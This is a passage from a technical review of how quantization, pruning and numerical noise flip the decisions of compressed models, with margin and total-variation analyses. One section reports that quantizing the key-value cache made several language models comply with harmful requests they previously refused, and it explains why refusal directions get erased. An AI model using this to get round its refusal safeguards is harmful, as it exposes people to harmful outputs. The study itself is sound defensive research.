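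Ford and colleagues think both groups are working on essentially the same problem. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also test it in noise. The test is easy to run, and it would have exposed every failed defence they examined, because none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a defence can fail this test and still work. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes to each pixel, apparently by learning to round pixels towards black or white, yet in Gaussian noise of scale 0.3 it was only 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

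## How compression moves margins and flips decisions

Compressing a model changes its logits on every input, so any decision with a small enough margin can flip. Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's, which can miss most of the flips. Dutta and colleagues compared 16-bit language models with versions made by six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, and found that answers flipped even though accuracy mostly held. They found the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after removing layers and after pruning individual weights.

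Compression can flip many decisions while accuracy barely changes, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Shewale and colleagues quantized a one-billion-parameter reward model to 4 bits and had it choose the better answer in 2,985 pairs. Its accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 4.0% of its choices flipped, with 60 becoming wrong and 59 becoming right. Their paper is a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports the same pattern in social bias tests on 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same, and uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

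### Quantization as noise on the margin

In Shewale and colleagues' model, quantization adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ to every margin m, so

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ).

When σ = 0.5, a decision flips with probability 31% if its margin is 0.25, 2.3% if its margin is 1, and 0.003% if its margin is 2.

The overall flip rate is the average of this probability over all the margins, and only margins within two or three σ of zero contribute much. If each unit of margin in that range contains a share f of decisions, the average is about 0.4·f·σ. For example, if 10% of decisions have margins between 0 and 1, another 10% between 1 and 2, and σ is 0.5, then about 2% of decisions flip. Doubling either the noise or the share of decisions near zero doubles the number of flips.

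To test the formula, Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half of the benchmark's pairs, without using any flips, and used it to predict the flip rate on the other half. They studied eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and four methods of 4-bit quantization. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of choices flipped. In every combination of model and method, at least about 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ.

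The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations tested, usually by 20 to 45%. The paper does not explain why, but the shifts may not be Gaussian. If most shifts are small and a few are very large, the large ones raise σ a lot but flip few extra decisions. Overestimating flips is the safer error, but the formula is not guaranteed to overestimate them for other models.

The formula fails for some generative judges, which are language models that read two answers and write which is better. Their margin is the logit for the verdict "A" minus the logit for "B". In two of six tests, the formula predicted too few flips. The worst case was a judge with 3 billion parameters, for which the formula predicted a flip rate of 23.6% and the true rate was 37.6%. Judges sometimes changed their verdict at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where Gaussian noise would almost never cause a flip.

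Compression flipped a smaller share of decisions in larger reward models. Within one family, the flip rate under one quantization method fell from 6.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.2% at 8 billion. The noise fell from 0.34 to 0.10 times the standard deviation of the margins, so fewer decisions had margins small enough for it to flip.

Φ(−|m|/σ) always falls as |m| rises, so the formula and the raw margin rank decisions by risk in the same order, with an AUROC of 0.927. Shewale and colleagues predicted the number of flips better by counting flips on a sample of similar data than by using the formula. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining flips than for predicting them.

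Flips also matter less in some uses than in others. When six pairs of model and quantization method each picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, quantization changed the selected solution on 14.6 to 65.7% of problems but the final answer on only 2.6 to 9.6%, because many of the solutions reach the same answer. The harm was clearer when the choices included wrong solutions written to persuade. In models below 8 billion parameters, one quantization method changed 146 choices from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right. Wrong choices flipped at a higher rate, but the models had made far more right choices before quantization. In a second family of models, a different method changed more choices from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

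### Margins that shrink or shift

The noise model assumes that quantization moves margins up as often as down. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, instead propose that it shrinks them. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, describe the account: margins shrink roughly in proportion to their size, and the fitted shrinkage predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point. In symbols, the new margin is about

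c·m + b,

where c is the slope and b is an offset.

Shrinkage alone cannot flip a decision. With a slope of c = 0.8 and an offset of b = 0, a margin of 1 becomes 0.8 and a margin of 0.1 becomes 0.08, and both decisions stand. But the real margins scatter around the fitted line, and scatter is more likely to flip decisions with smaller margins. If the scatter is normal with a standard deviation of 0.4, a decision with a margin of 1 has a 0.6% chance of flipping without shrinkage and a 2.3% chance after its margin shrinks to 0.8. An offset can flip decisions even without scatter. With c = 1 and b = −0.3, every decision with a margin below 0.3 flips and no other decision does.

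*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) tested the linear account on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text, a question and a list of options, then gives each option a probability. When its weights were rounded, the margins shifted but hardly shrank, with fitted slopes between 0.95 and 1.01 and offsets between −0.02 and −1.23. The fitted lines predicted flip rates on held-out questions to within 1.1 percentage points. The predictions missed by up to 9.0 points when layers were deleted or thinned, or weights were set to zero.

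Random noise can produce an offset of this kind. Suppose the top option leads each of two rivals by 1, and quantization independently moves each lead up or down by 0.5 at random. The new margin is the smaller of the two leads, which is 0.5 in three of the four equally likely cases and 1.5 in the other, so it averages 0.75. The noise doesn't change either lead on average, but the average margin falls by 0.25 because it depends on whichever rival ends up closest. This effect doesn't arise when a reward model compares two answers, because there is only one rival.

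Whether margins shrink probably depends on the model and the quantization method. Khan and Tiwari studied one type of model, so their result is weak evidence against an account fitted to 16 others. Shewale and colleagues did find shrinkage in their reward models, but the amount depended on the method, and allowing for the shrinkage didn't improve their predictions of which choices would flip.

### Rounding, removed layers and zeroed weights

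Khan and Tiwari also tested how flips depend on the kind of compression and on the questions. They used familiar questions, with the same sets of options as the model's training data, and new questions, with options the model had not seen. They also used 800 questions from public benchmarks such as MMLU, which are far from anything in the model's training data. They compared each compressed model's answer with the uncompressed model's answer in 32-bit precision.

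| Change to the model | Familiar questions | New options | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) | 0.2% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Top 4 of 28 layers removed | 0.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Top 6 layers removed | 0.9% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Top 8 layers removed | 2.5% | 2.2% | 24.2% |
| Smallest 30% of weights set to zero | 7.4% | 8.8% | 29.4% |
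| 4 of 16 attention heads removed | 27.6% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Rounding to 4 bits flips 4.3% of answers to familiar questions and 21.4% of answers on the public benchmarks. Most of this difference is due to the margins. Only 4% of the familiar questions have a margin below 1, compared with 59% of the benchmark questions, so the same shift in the logits flips many more answers on the benchmarks. A developer who measures flips only on data like the training data will therefore underestimate how often they occur on unfamiliar inputs.

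The benchmark figures come from a stress test, though. The uncompressed model gets only 36.8% of those questions right, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Of the 171 answers that 4-bit rounding changed, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right and 71 from one wrong answer to another. Changed answers do little to lower accuracy when a model is close to guessing. *Sirius-Tiamat* is also an unreviewed preprint, and other language models produced its familiar questions and their labels.

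Quantization stores each weight as a small integer and multiplies it by a scale, which sets the gap between levels. The table's 4-bit row depends on how many weights share a scale. If a whole weight matrix shares one, its largest weight widens the gap for all the others. On the familiar and new questions together, 4-bit rounding flipped 75.6% of answers with one scale per matrix, 9.6% with one per output channel and 5.5% with one for every 32 weights, so the bit width alone is a poor guide to how many decisions will flip.

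With the top seven layers removed, the model's average confidence in its top option fell from 92% to 35%, but only 1% of its answers to the familiar and new questions changed. This looks like shrinkage with little scatter. With six layers removed, dividing all the logits by a single fitted number, which cannot change any answer, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar questions from 39.2% to 3.6%. This pattern also shows why total variation, which Felicio uses to predict flip rates in language models, tracked flips for rounding here but not for removed layers.

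Which layers are removed matters more than how many. Removing only the bottom layer flipped 70% of answers. The small effect of removing top layers may also be specific to this model. On the same mix of questions, removing six top layers flipped 3.7% of answers in this model and 21.4% in a similar model built on a different encoder.

Setting the smallest weights to zero did damage more gradually:

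| Weights set to zero | Answers flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.3% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 87.0% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 85.2% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 77.4% |
| 90% | 77.9% | 22.9% |

Zeroing a tenth of the weights changed 42 of 1,494 answers but reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points. Khan and Tiwari also compared methods at equal storage. With 600 MiB for the whole model, the best rounding scheme they tested flipped 1.5% of all answers, and the best set of deleted layers flipped 11.9%. They did not retrain the model after deleting layers for this comparison. After twelve layers were deleted, two rounds of training to imitate the original model reduced flips on familiar questions from 44% to 9%, but 45% of the benchmark answers still differed.

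### When the margin no longer predicts flips

To run a trained model on a phone or a server, developers convert it to another software format and often quantize it in the process. In another preprint, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) did this with four image classifiers and a sentiment model, using the documented settings of four converters. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision, so software differences alone changed no decisions in these tests.

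Converting image networks to 8-bit integers changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of their decisions in the four cases where accuracy on 7,854 images stayed within one percentage point of the original's. One converter fixed 102 of the errors made by ResNet-50, a standard image network, and introduced 114 new ones. A typical flip from another converter changed the label from golden retriever to cocker spaniel. The original network had given the two breeds probabilities of 0.14 and 0.12, a margin of only 0.02.

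The original margin was a good predictor of which decisions would flip in every 8-bit version of ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.97. Rane had predicted before the main runs that the AUROC would reach at least 0.85 for every image classifier and converter. That prediction failed for two small networks designed for phones, where the AUROC fell as low as 0.63 and 8-bit conversion reduced accuracy by 2.6 to 84 points. When compression changes the logits a lot on most images, a large margin offers little protection against flips.

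The 8-bit flips also depended on chance, because converters choose the scales by running the network on a sample of images. When Rane repeated one conversion of ResNet-50 with a different sample of 256 images, the two versions disagreed on 3.4% of decisions, nearly as often as the first disagreed with the original (4.1%). A flip rate measured on one version therefore describes that version, and another made with the same settings will flip decisions on a partly different set of inputs.

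Small margins still provide a test that takes little compute. Rane picked the 200 training images with the smallest margins in the original network and flagged a converted network if its decision on any of them flipped. This caught all 40 converted image networks that flipped at least 0.5% of decisions, with no false alarms on the exact conversions. Two hundred random images caught 95% of the same networks, so most were easy to catch. The low-margin images were better for judging how serious the problem was, because they ranked the networks almost exactly as the full test set did.

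The margin also doesn't account for how far compression shifts the logits, which varies from input to input. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, measured how much worse language models predict each of 10,000 web documents after quantization. Across 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods, the two methods' errors had an average correlation of 0.82. So very different methods mostly damage the same texts, and something in the original model must largely determine which ones.

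Chang and colleagues (EMNLP) trace this to the size of the model's internal activations. The texts with the largest errors have smaller activations in the upper layers. A normalization step then rescales these activations and weakens the few extreme values that dominate the other texts, so the smaller activations come out larger. Larger activations amplify the rounding errors in the weights that follow. For the 3-bit methods, the size of the activations in the original model's last layer had an average correlation of −0.66 to −0.80 with the error after compression, depending on the model. The study measured changes in probability, not flips. If its result carries over to flips, a single σ for all inputs is too simple, and a predictor that combines the margin with activation size should do better than the margin alone.

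### Refusals that turn into compliance

Average measures can also hide flips in behaviour that developers deliberately trained, such as refusing harmful requests. While a language model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token in a key-value (KV) cache. For long texts this cache takes up most of the memory, so operators quantize it and leave the weights unchanged. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested how this affects refusals in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of harmful requests that the 16-bit model refused but the quantized one answered. Their paper lists no journal or conference.

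With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1's perplexity got much worse, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. An operator who watched only perplexity would have accepted Mistral and rejected Llama, the safer of the two.

No single number of bits was safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits and lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2. Zero-mean noise can't explain losses of about 90%, because it flips a two-way decision at most half the time. Either quantization pushes these models systematically towards compliance, or it breaks them so badly that their answers no longer count as refusals. The second explanation seems likely for Qwen, because its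 perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. Mistral is more worrying because it still writes normally.

Xu and colleagues think refusals are fragile because they depend on a few directions among the model's activations, while perplexity averages over all of them. Rounding can erase such a direction when another channel (one coordinate of the stored vectors) has a much wider range. With a shared scale, 4 bits divide the widest range into 15 steps. If that range is 30, each step is 2, and a channel that varies only between −1 and 1 gets at most two levels. Giving each channel its own scale restores the lost detail. At the most sensitive layer, this prevented more than 70% of the lost refusals in models such as Gemma-2 and Mistral, but only 30 to 70% in Llama and Qwen. Xu and colleagues also restored refusals by keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

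The problem also appears in ordinary serving software. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with a standard 8-bit floating-point cache in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. It lost 7.1% with a more precise 8-bit format, and only 0.2% with simulated rounding to evenly spaced 8-bit levels. A test that uses simulated rounding can therefore miss most of the flips that the deployed format causes.

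### Flips without any compression

Some decisions flip even without compression. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On graphics processors, the order depends partly on the size of the batch, the group of requests processed together. The same request can therefore get different logits depending on how many others are in its batch.

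In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the top token of a half-billion-parameter language model at 32,640 positions when it processed each text alone and in batches of 32. In 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), the top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%). All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions with a margin below 0.05. No top tokens changed when the model processed each text alone twice, so batching caused the changes.

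The noise depended almost entirely on the number format. BF16, another 16-bit format, has three fewer bits of precision than FP16, so its steps are eight times as coarse, and the noise was eight times as large. In a comparison on one type of graphics processor, 45 tokens flipped in FP16, 320 in BF16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Eight times the noise produced about seven times as many flips, which is close to what the noise model predicts when margins are spread evenly near zero.

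Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the noise can happen to disappear at a particular text length. With texts of 512 tokens in BF16, every batch size they tried gave identical results, but with 384 tokens, batches of 8 changed the margin at more than half of the positions. Testing at only one text length can therefore make a system look perfectly repeatable when it isn't. Their paper, like Xu and colleagues', lists no journal or conference.

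Rare token flips can change most long answers, because each token depends on the ones before it. If 0.2% of tokens flipped independently, 45% of 300-token answers would contain at least one flip. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (reviewed on OpenReview), Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16, always choosing the most likely token. The two formats produced different text for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

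On 59 of 100 mathematics problems, a small model's answers differed between the two formats. Where the two texts first differed, the median margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the top two tokens were tied in BF16. In matched answers that stayed the same, the median margin was about 5.9. A change in the text often leaves the result unchanged. On a programming benchmark, one model wrote identical programs in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but 97.6% of the pairs had the same test result. But on mathematics problems, 19% of the same model's final answers changed between correct and incorrect.

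Any measurement of compression's effect includes some of this noise. In another unreviewed preprint, Blagojevich and Sunderland separated the effect from the noise on 2,400 decisions by two models that choose from fixed options. They compared quantized models with 16-bit versions running on the same engine (the software that runs the model), then measured the effects of other changes by themselves.

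| What changed | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, 16-bit, llama.cpp engine | 0% | 0% |
| Restart, 16-bit, vLLM engine | 0% | 0.17% |
| Restart, 4-bit (NVFP4), vLLM engine | 0.83% | 0.92% |
| Different engine, 16-bit | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size from 1 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| 4-bit quantization | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

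Both 4-bit formats flipped 5.79% of the smaller model's decisions, and on the larger model they flipped 3.50% and 5.67%. These rates are all well above those caused by restarting the model or changing the engine or batch. The 8-bit rates are not always clearly higher. One 8-bit format flipped 21 of the smaller model's decisions, while restarting the 4-bit version with identical settings flipped 20.

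Here too, most of the 4-bit flips were not visible in the accuracy score. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

How often answers flip without compression varies from one system to another. Khan and Tiwari reran their uncompressed model in 32-bit arithmetic with other batch sizes and with the questions in reverse order, and none of its 2,294 answers changed. They used one graphics processor and one version of the software, so a different setup could add flips. A tester therefore has to rerun the uncompressed model with the same changes of engine, batch size and server before attributing a small flip rate to compression.

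## Provable bounds and measured laws for the number of flips

Published reports on compressed language models often state how much compression changed the model's probabilities, but not how many decisions it changed. Felicio studied how to get the second number from the first. Her main measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and its compressed copy gives them 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, the total variation is (0.05 + 0.07 + 0.02)/2 = 0.07.

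She made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included several methods of quantization and pruning, removing layers, quantizing the key-value cache and adding random noise to the weights. She ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token at every position. She computed the flip rate and the average total variation over these positions. Because the copy always continues from the original's text, one flip cannot cause others later.

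### A bound for any change to the model

Suppose that token a is on top in the original model and token b in the copy. Write p for the original's probabilities, q for the copy's, and δ for the original's probability margin at that position. Since q(b) is at least q(a),

δ ≤ p(a) − p(b) ≤ [p(a) − q(a)] + [q(b) − p(b)].

The first bracket is the amount of probability that token a lost, and the second is the amount that token b gained. Both distributions sum to 1, so the probability lost across all tokens equals the probability gained, and this amount is the total variation. Neither bracket can exceed the total variation, so a flip requires a total variation of at least δ/2 at that position.

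To bound the flip rate, pick any threshold h and let F(h) be the share of positions with a margin below h. Assume the worst, that all of these flip. A position with a larger margin can flip only if its total variation is at least h/2. By Markov's inequality, at most a share 2·TV/h of positions can have that much, or the average would exceed TV. Therefore

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2·TV/h.

If TV = 0.02 and F(h) = 0.3h, so 3% of positions have a margin below 0.1, the bound is 0.3h + 0.04/h. It is smallest at h ≈ 0.37, where each term is about 11% and the total is about 22%.

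Some of this is slack in Markov's inequality. The most damaging change would flip the positions with the smallest margins and use a total variation of exactly δ/2 at each. With the same total variation overall, it could flip every position with a margin below 0.52, which is 15.5% of all positions. A copy could also change its probabilities without reordering any tokens, which would flip nothing. A total variation of 0.02 is therefore compatible with any flip rate from 0 to 15.5%.

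### The measured law

In Felicio's experiments, the flip rate was close to the total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. The table compares this law with the bound, again for F(h) = 0.3h.

| Total variation | Bound | Most flips possible | Measured law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11.0% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 21.9% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
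| 0.05 | 34.6% | 24.5% | 5.3% |

The bound on the number of flips grows with the square root of the total variation, while the measured law is proportional to the total variation, so the bound exceeds the law's prediction by the largest factor when compression is mild. Felicio recomputed the final logits in 32-bit precision for 42 pairs of model and text. In these pairs, no compressed copy had more flips than its bound allowed, and the median copy had 16% of the number allowed.

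The worst case requires a change that concentrates on near-ties, where the margin is small, and always pushes them towards a flip. Compression instead changes the logits in most positions, and it lowered small margins only about half the time (a median of 50.4%).

A simple case shows why the ratio is near one. Suppose only two tokens compete, each unit of logit margin contains the same share ρ of positions, and compression moves every margin up or down by a small amount a. Only downward moves can cause flips, and only where the margin is below a, so the flip rate is ρa/2. The total variation at a position with logit margin g is a·σ(g)·σ(−g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) is the top token's probability. The product σ(g)·σ(−g) integrates to exactly one half over positive g, so the average total variation is also ρa/2. If ρ = 0.15 and a = 0.27, both are about 2%.

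In real models, small margins are more common than larger ones, which raises the ratio relative to this case, and tokens outside the top two also change probability, which lowers it. These effects largely cancel because both are strongest where the model is uncertain and many tokens have similar probabilities.

Felicio also proves an exact result for tiny, independent Gaussian noise of equal size on every logit:

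flip rate / TV → √2·ρ / E[k(p)], where k(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ·√(1 − 2pᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ²).

Here ρ is the share of positions per unit of logit margin, measured at zero margin, and E averages over positions. The noise scale cancels, so the limit depends only on the original model's outputs. The limit overestimates the measured ratio by a median of 9%. Much of that error comes from treating the noise as tiny. Computing flips and total variation under noise of realistic size reduced the median error to 3.2%.

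The law therefore depends on compression acting like random noise on the logits. It fails when a model mainly becomes less confident, as Khan and Tiwari's encoder did when they deleted its top layers.

### Why KL divergence misleads across texts

Most reports give the KL divergence instead of total variation. A small shift of size a in the logits changes the margin and the total variation in proportion to a, but KL in proportion to a². The flip rate should therefore be proportional to the square root of KL, and for a given model and text it nearly is. After fitting one constant for each pair of model and text, Felicio predicted the flip rates of other copies with a median error of 2.4% from KL and 1.6% from total variation.

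The constant does not carry over to other texts, because KL is averaged over all positions before the square root is taken. Two texts can have the same average KL of 0.01 but different flip rates. If every position in the first text has a KL of 0.01, the root is 0.1 everywhere. If 16% of positions in the second have a KL of 0.0625 and the rest have zero, the root averages only 0.04. Total variation is about 0.47 times the root at each position, which gives flip rates of about 5% for the first text and 2% for the second.

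Worked solutions to school mathematics problems resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Ordinary prose is closer to the first text. Across all her pairs of model and text, the number of flips per unit of the square root of the KL divergence varied by a factor of four.

This can reverse a comparison between two published results. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence. For copies of the same model on the same text, KL misordered 0.2% of pairs and total variation misordered none. Across different models and texts, KL misordered 10.8% and total variation 1.3%.

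Because the flip rate scales roughly with the square root of KL, a percentage reduction in KL overstates the reduction in flips. Google's Gemma 3 models come in versions trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. These versions had 29 to 57% of the KL of ordinary 4-bit rounding, but 55 to 77% of its flip rate.

### Tests registered in advance

The ratio of flips to total variation was found by exploring 802 copies and might not hold elsewhere, so Felicio twice wrote down predictions before generating new data. The first test used Python programs and eight of the models she had already studied. The ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. Her registered range, 0.76 to 1.29, was so wide that falling within it proves little, but the narrow spread of the results is good evidence that the ratio holds beyond the original data.

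Her predictions about KL did much worse. She had predicted that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a common curve relating KL to flips. The prediction failed for all eight models, with deviations of up to 43%. This criterion was stricter than her original claim, and only 38% of her earlier data would have met it. A formula that corrected KL for its uneven spread across tokens missed its 15% tolerance for five of the eight models. When she later replaced KL with total variation, the median deviation fell from 7.5% to 2.7%, but she had not registered that comparison in advance.

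The second test used three new models, four kinds of text, and compressed versions that ran on real low-precision software or came from the developer. Of these 38 versions, 37 had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. The exception, an 8-bit version of Mistral-Nemo on code, had a ratio of 0.85.

Other criteria failed in this test, mostly on code. The median ratio on code was 0.905 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, below the registered minimum of 0.99. Only 58% of Mistral-Nemo's versions had a ratio in the expected range there, and the criterion required 90%. Felicio also used one text to predict a model's flips on another, with a limit of 10% on the median error. The median error from total variation was 9.5% for Qwen2.5, 9.8% for Granite and 15.6% for Mistral-Nemo. The errors from KL were 34 to 53%.

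These failures are small in practical terms. At a total variation of 0.02, a ratio of 0.905 means 1.8% flips instead of 2.1%. But they show that the ratio is not constant, and an estimate from total variation can be off by 10 or 15% on an unfamiliar model. The tests provide no evidence about 8-bit floating-point formats, because 10 of the 12 runs that used such a format produced invalid logits.

### A bound from the rounding errors

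Measuring total variation requires running both models, and someone who has done that can count the flips directly. A bound on flips would be more useful if total variation could be limited without comparing the outputs. Liu and Zhu (2026) derive such a limit in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, which is about attacks that reconstruct private images, such as faces, from a model's outputs.

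Their bound on flips is the same as Felicio's, with h written as 2t. They then bound the total variation by adding up the rounding errors inside the network:

TV ≤ (√M/2) · Σₖ Lₖ·E‖eₖ‖.

M is the number of classes, eₖ is the error that rounding introduces at place k in the network, and Lₖ is a Lipschitz constant for everything after that place.

The weak point is Lₖ, because Lipschitz bounds for deep networks are usually far too large, and a bound on total variation is useless if it exceeds 1. Liu and Zhu plot their results for an idealized case with these factors set to 1. The plots show how the bounds shrink with more bits, but not how many of a real network's decisions will change.

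A flip rate also limits how much quantization can change the information that a model's labels carry about its inputs. If a share η of labels changes, Liu and Zhu prove that the mutual information between input and label changes by at most

−η·log η − (1 − η)·log(1 − η) + η·log(M − 1),

as long as η is no more than 1 − 1/M. With 50 classes, a flip rate of 2% allows a change of at most 0.18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while the labels can carry at most 3.91. For the class probabilities there is a similar bound, with total variation in place of η and twice the size.

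These guarantees weaken quickly as flips become common. When Liu and Zhu quantized the weights and activations of ResNet-50 to 4 bits, 17.6% of labels changed for faces, 38.9% for palm prints and 82.3% for irises. With 38.9% of labels changed across the 50 palm-print classes, the formula allows a change of up to 2.2 nats, more than half the maximum. It limits the size of the change but not its direction, so it cannot show whether quantization made the model more private.

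### Close calls in vector search

Vector search finds the stored items most similar to a query by comparing distances between lists of numbers. To save memory, some systems store only one or two bits per number. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, ask how often this changes which of two candidates is closer. The margin is the difference between the two exact distances, and the error is the amount by which quantization changes that difference. For any threshold τ,

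P(flip) ≤ P(margin ≤ τ) + P(|error| ≥ τ).

This has the same structure as the bound for language models, but the second term is the actual frequency of large errors, with no need for Markov's inequality.

Xiao and Cao estimated both terms on calibration data, chose the best of nine thresholds, and used the sum as a risk score for 24 combinations of dataset and code (the scheme that turns numbers into bits). The score was far too high as a prediction, exceeding the observed flip rate by an average of 25.5 percentage points for ranking candidates and 23.6 for pruning links from the search graph. For ranking, the excess ranged from 8 to 61 points.

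The score overestimates flips because it counts every comparison with a small margin or a large error as a flip, even when the error widens the margin. On one set of text embeddings, only 48.6% of comparisons flipped when the margin was less than a quarter of the typical error. The calibration estimates also have sampling error, so the score is not strictly a guarantee.

It was much better at ordering the 24 combinations, with a rank correlation with observed flips of 0.97 for ranking and 0.99 for pruning. A simpler score, a low percentile of the margins divided by the typical error, reached 0.91 and 0.99, and the data do not clearly show which of the two is better. The usual measure of quality, how well the quantized distances preserve the order of the exact ones, reached 0.74 for ranking and 0.05 for pruning.

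Rank correlation, the usual measure, can improve while flips become more frequent. Rotating the text embeddings before reducing them to two bits raised the rank correlation between quantized and exact distances from 0.747 to 0.907, but the flip rate for comparisons between each query's nearest neighbour and its other candidates rose from 5.83% to 8.81%. Rotation leaves all exact distances unchanged, so the margins were the same and the extra flips came from the errors. Errors in two distances from the same query are often correlated, so they tend to cancel when one distance is subtracted from the other. This error correlation was lower after rotation, and the average error also changed.

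Xiao and Cao get usable guarantees by counting flips on separate data. A rule fixed in advance accepts only comparisons with large enough margins. They draw n independent blocks, each with one query or graph node and its candidates, and record the average share C of comparisons that the rule accepts and the share F that it accepts and that flip. With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure rate among accepted comparisons is at most

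(F + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))) / C.

With 512 blocks and 95% confidence, the square-root term in the bound adds 5.4 percentage points even if nothing flips. The bounds averaged 9.1% for ranking and 10.5% for pruning with 512 blocks, and 6.8% and 8.0% with 1,024. Bounds based on close calls and large errors were looser, at 12.7% and 14.7% with 1,024 blocks. All these bounds apply to the average over future blocks from the same source, so any single accepted comparison may still flip.

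### Choosing a statement for the task

A developer who can run both models on the intended text should count the flips. Felicio notes that this takes no more computation than measuring a divergence. The law is useful for reading someone else's report: if a compressed model has a published total variation of 0.02, about 2% of its top tokens probably differ from the original's on the text used for the measurement. The proven bound still holds for changes that may not resemble random noise, such as fine-tuning, but the law needs checking first.

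Speculative decoding uses the law directly. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a larger model keeps them up to the first one it would not have chosen. In tests with vLLM, Felicio predicted the share of accepted tokens from total variation with an average error of 1.1 to 2.4%. Predictions from KL had errors of 2.5 to 5.1% on mathematics problems and about 18 to 22% on code. The draft model with the best predicted acceptance was not always the fastest, because the time per token also depends on the software that runs the model.

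Neither the bound nor the law measures how much the flips matter. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda, which also takes activation size into account, raised it by 4.8.

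## Whether a certificate survives pruning and quantization

A certificate is a proof about one set of weights, and compression changes those weights. The small ReLU network from the discussion of verifiers shows how the proof can fail:

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1

At (1, 0) the score is 1, and no perturbation shorter than 0.5 flips its sign. Pruning a single weight, the −1 on x₂ in the second neuron, turns that neuron into ReLU(x₁). The score at (1, 0) is still 1, so running both networks on this input reveals no difference. Near (1, 0), however, the pruned network computes 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches zero at a distance of 1/√5, or about 0.447. At (0.59, −0.21), which is 0.46 away from (1, 0), the original network's score is positive, as certified, but the pruned network's score is negative.

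### How much of the radius remains

Suppose a Lipschitz certificate gives the original model a radius of m/(√2·L), where m is the margin and L the model's Lipschitz constant. Call the set of inputs within this radius the ball, and suppose that compression changes every logit by at most q at every point of the ball. For a perturbation δ inside the ball:

1. On the unperturbed input, the original model's top output leads every rival by at least m.
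2. Moving to the perturbed input reduces this lead by at most √2·L·‖δ‖.
3. Replacing the original model with the compressed one lowers the top logit by at most q and raises a rival's by at most q, which costs at most another 2q.

The compressed model's lead is therefore at least m − √2·L·‖δ‖ − 2q, and its output can't flip as long as

‖δ‖ < (m − 2q) / (√2·L).

With a margin of 2, L = 1 and q = 0.3, the radius falls from 1.41 to 0.99. An input with a margin of 0.6 or less would lose its certificate. The formula uses only the original model's Lipschitz constant, so the compressed model's constant isn't needed.

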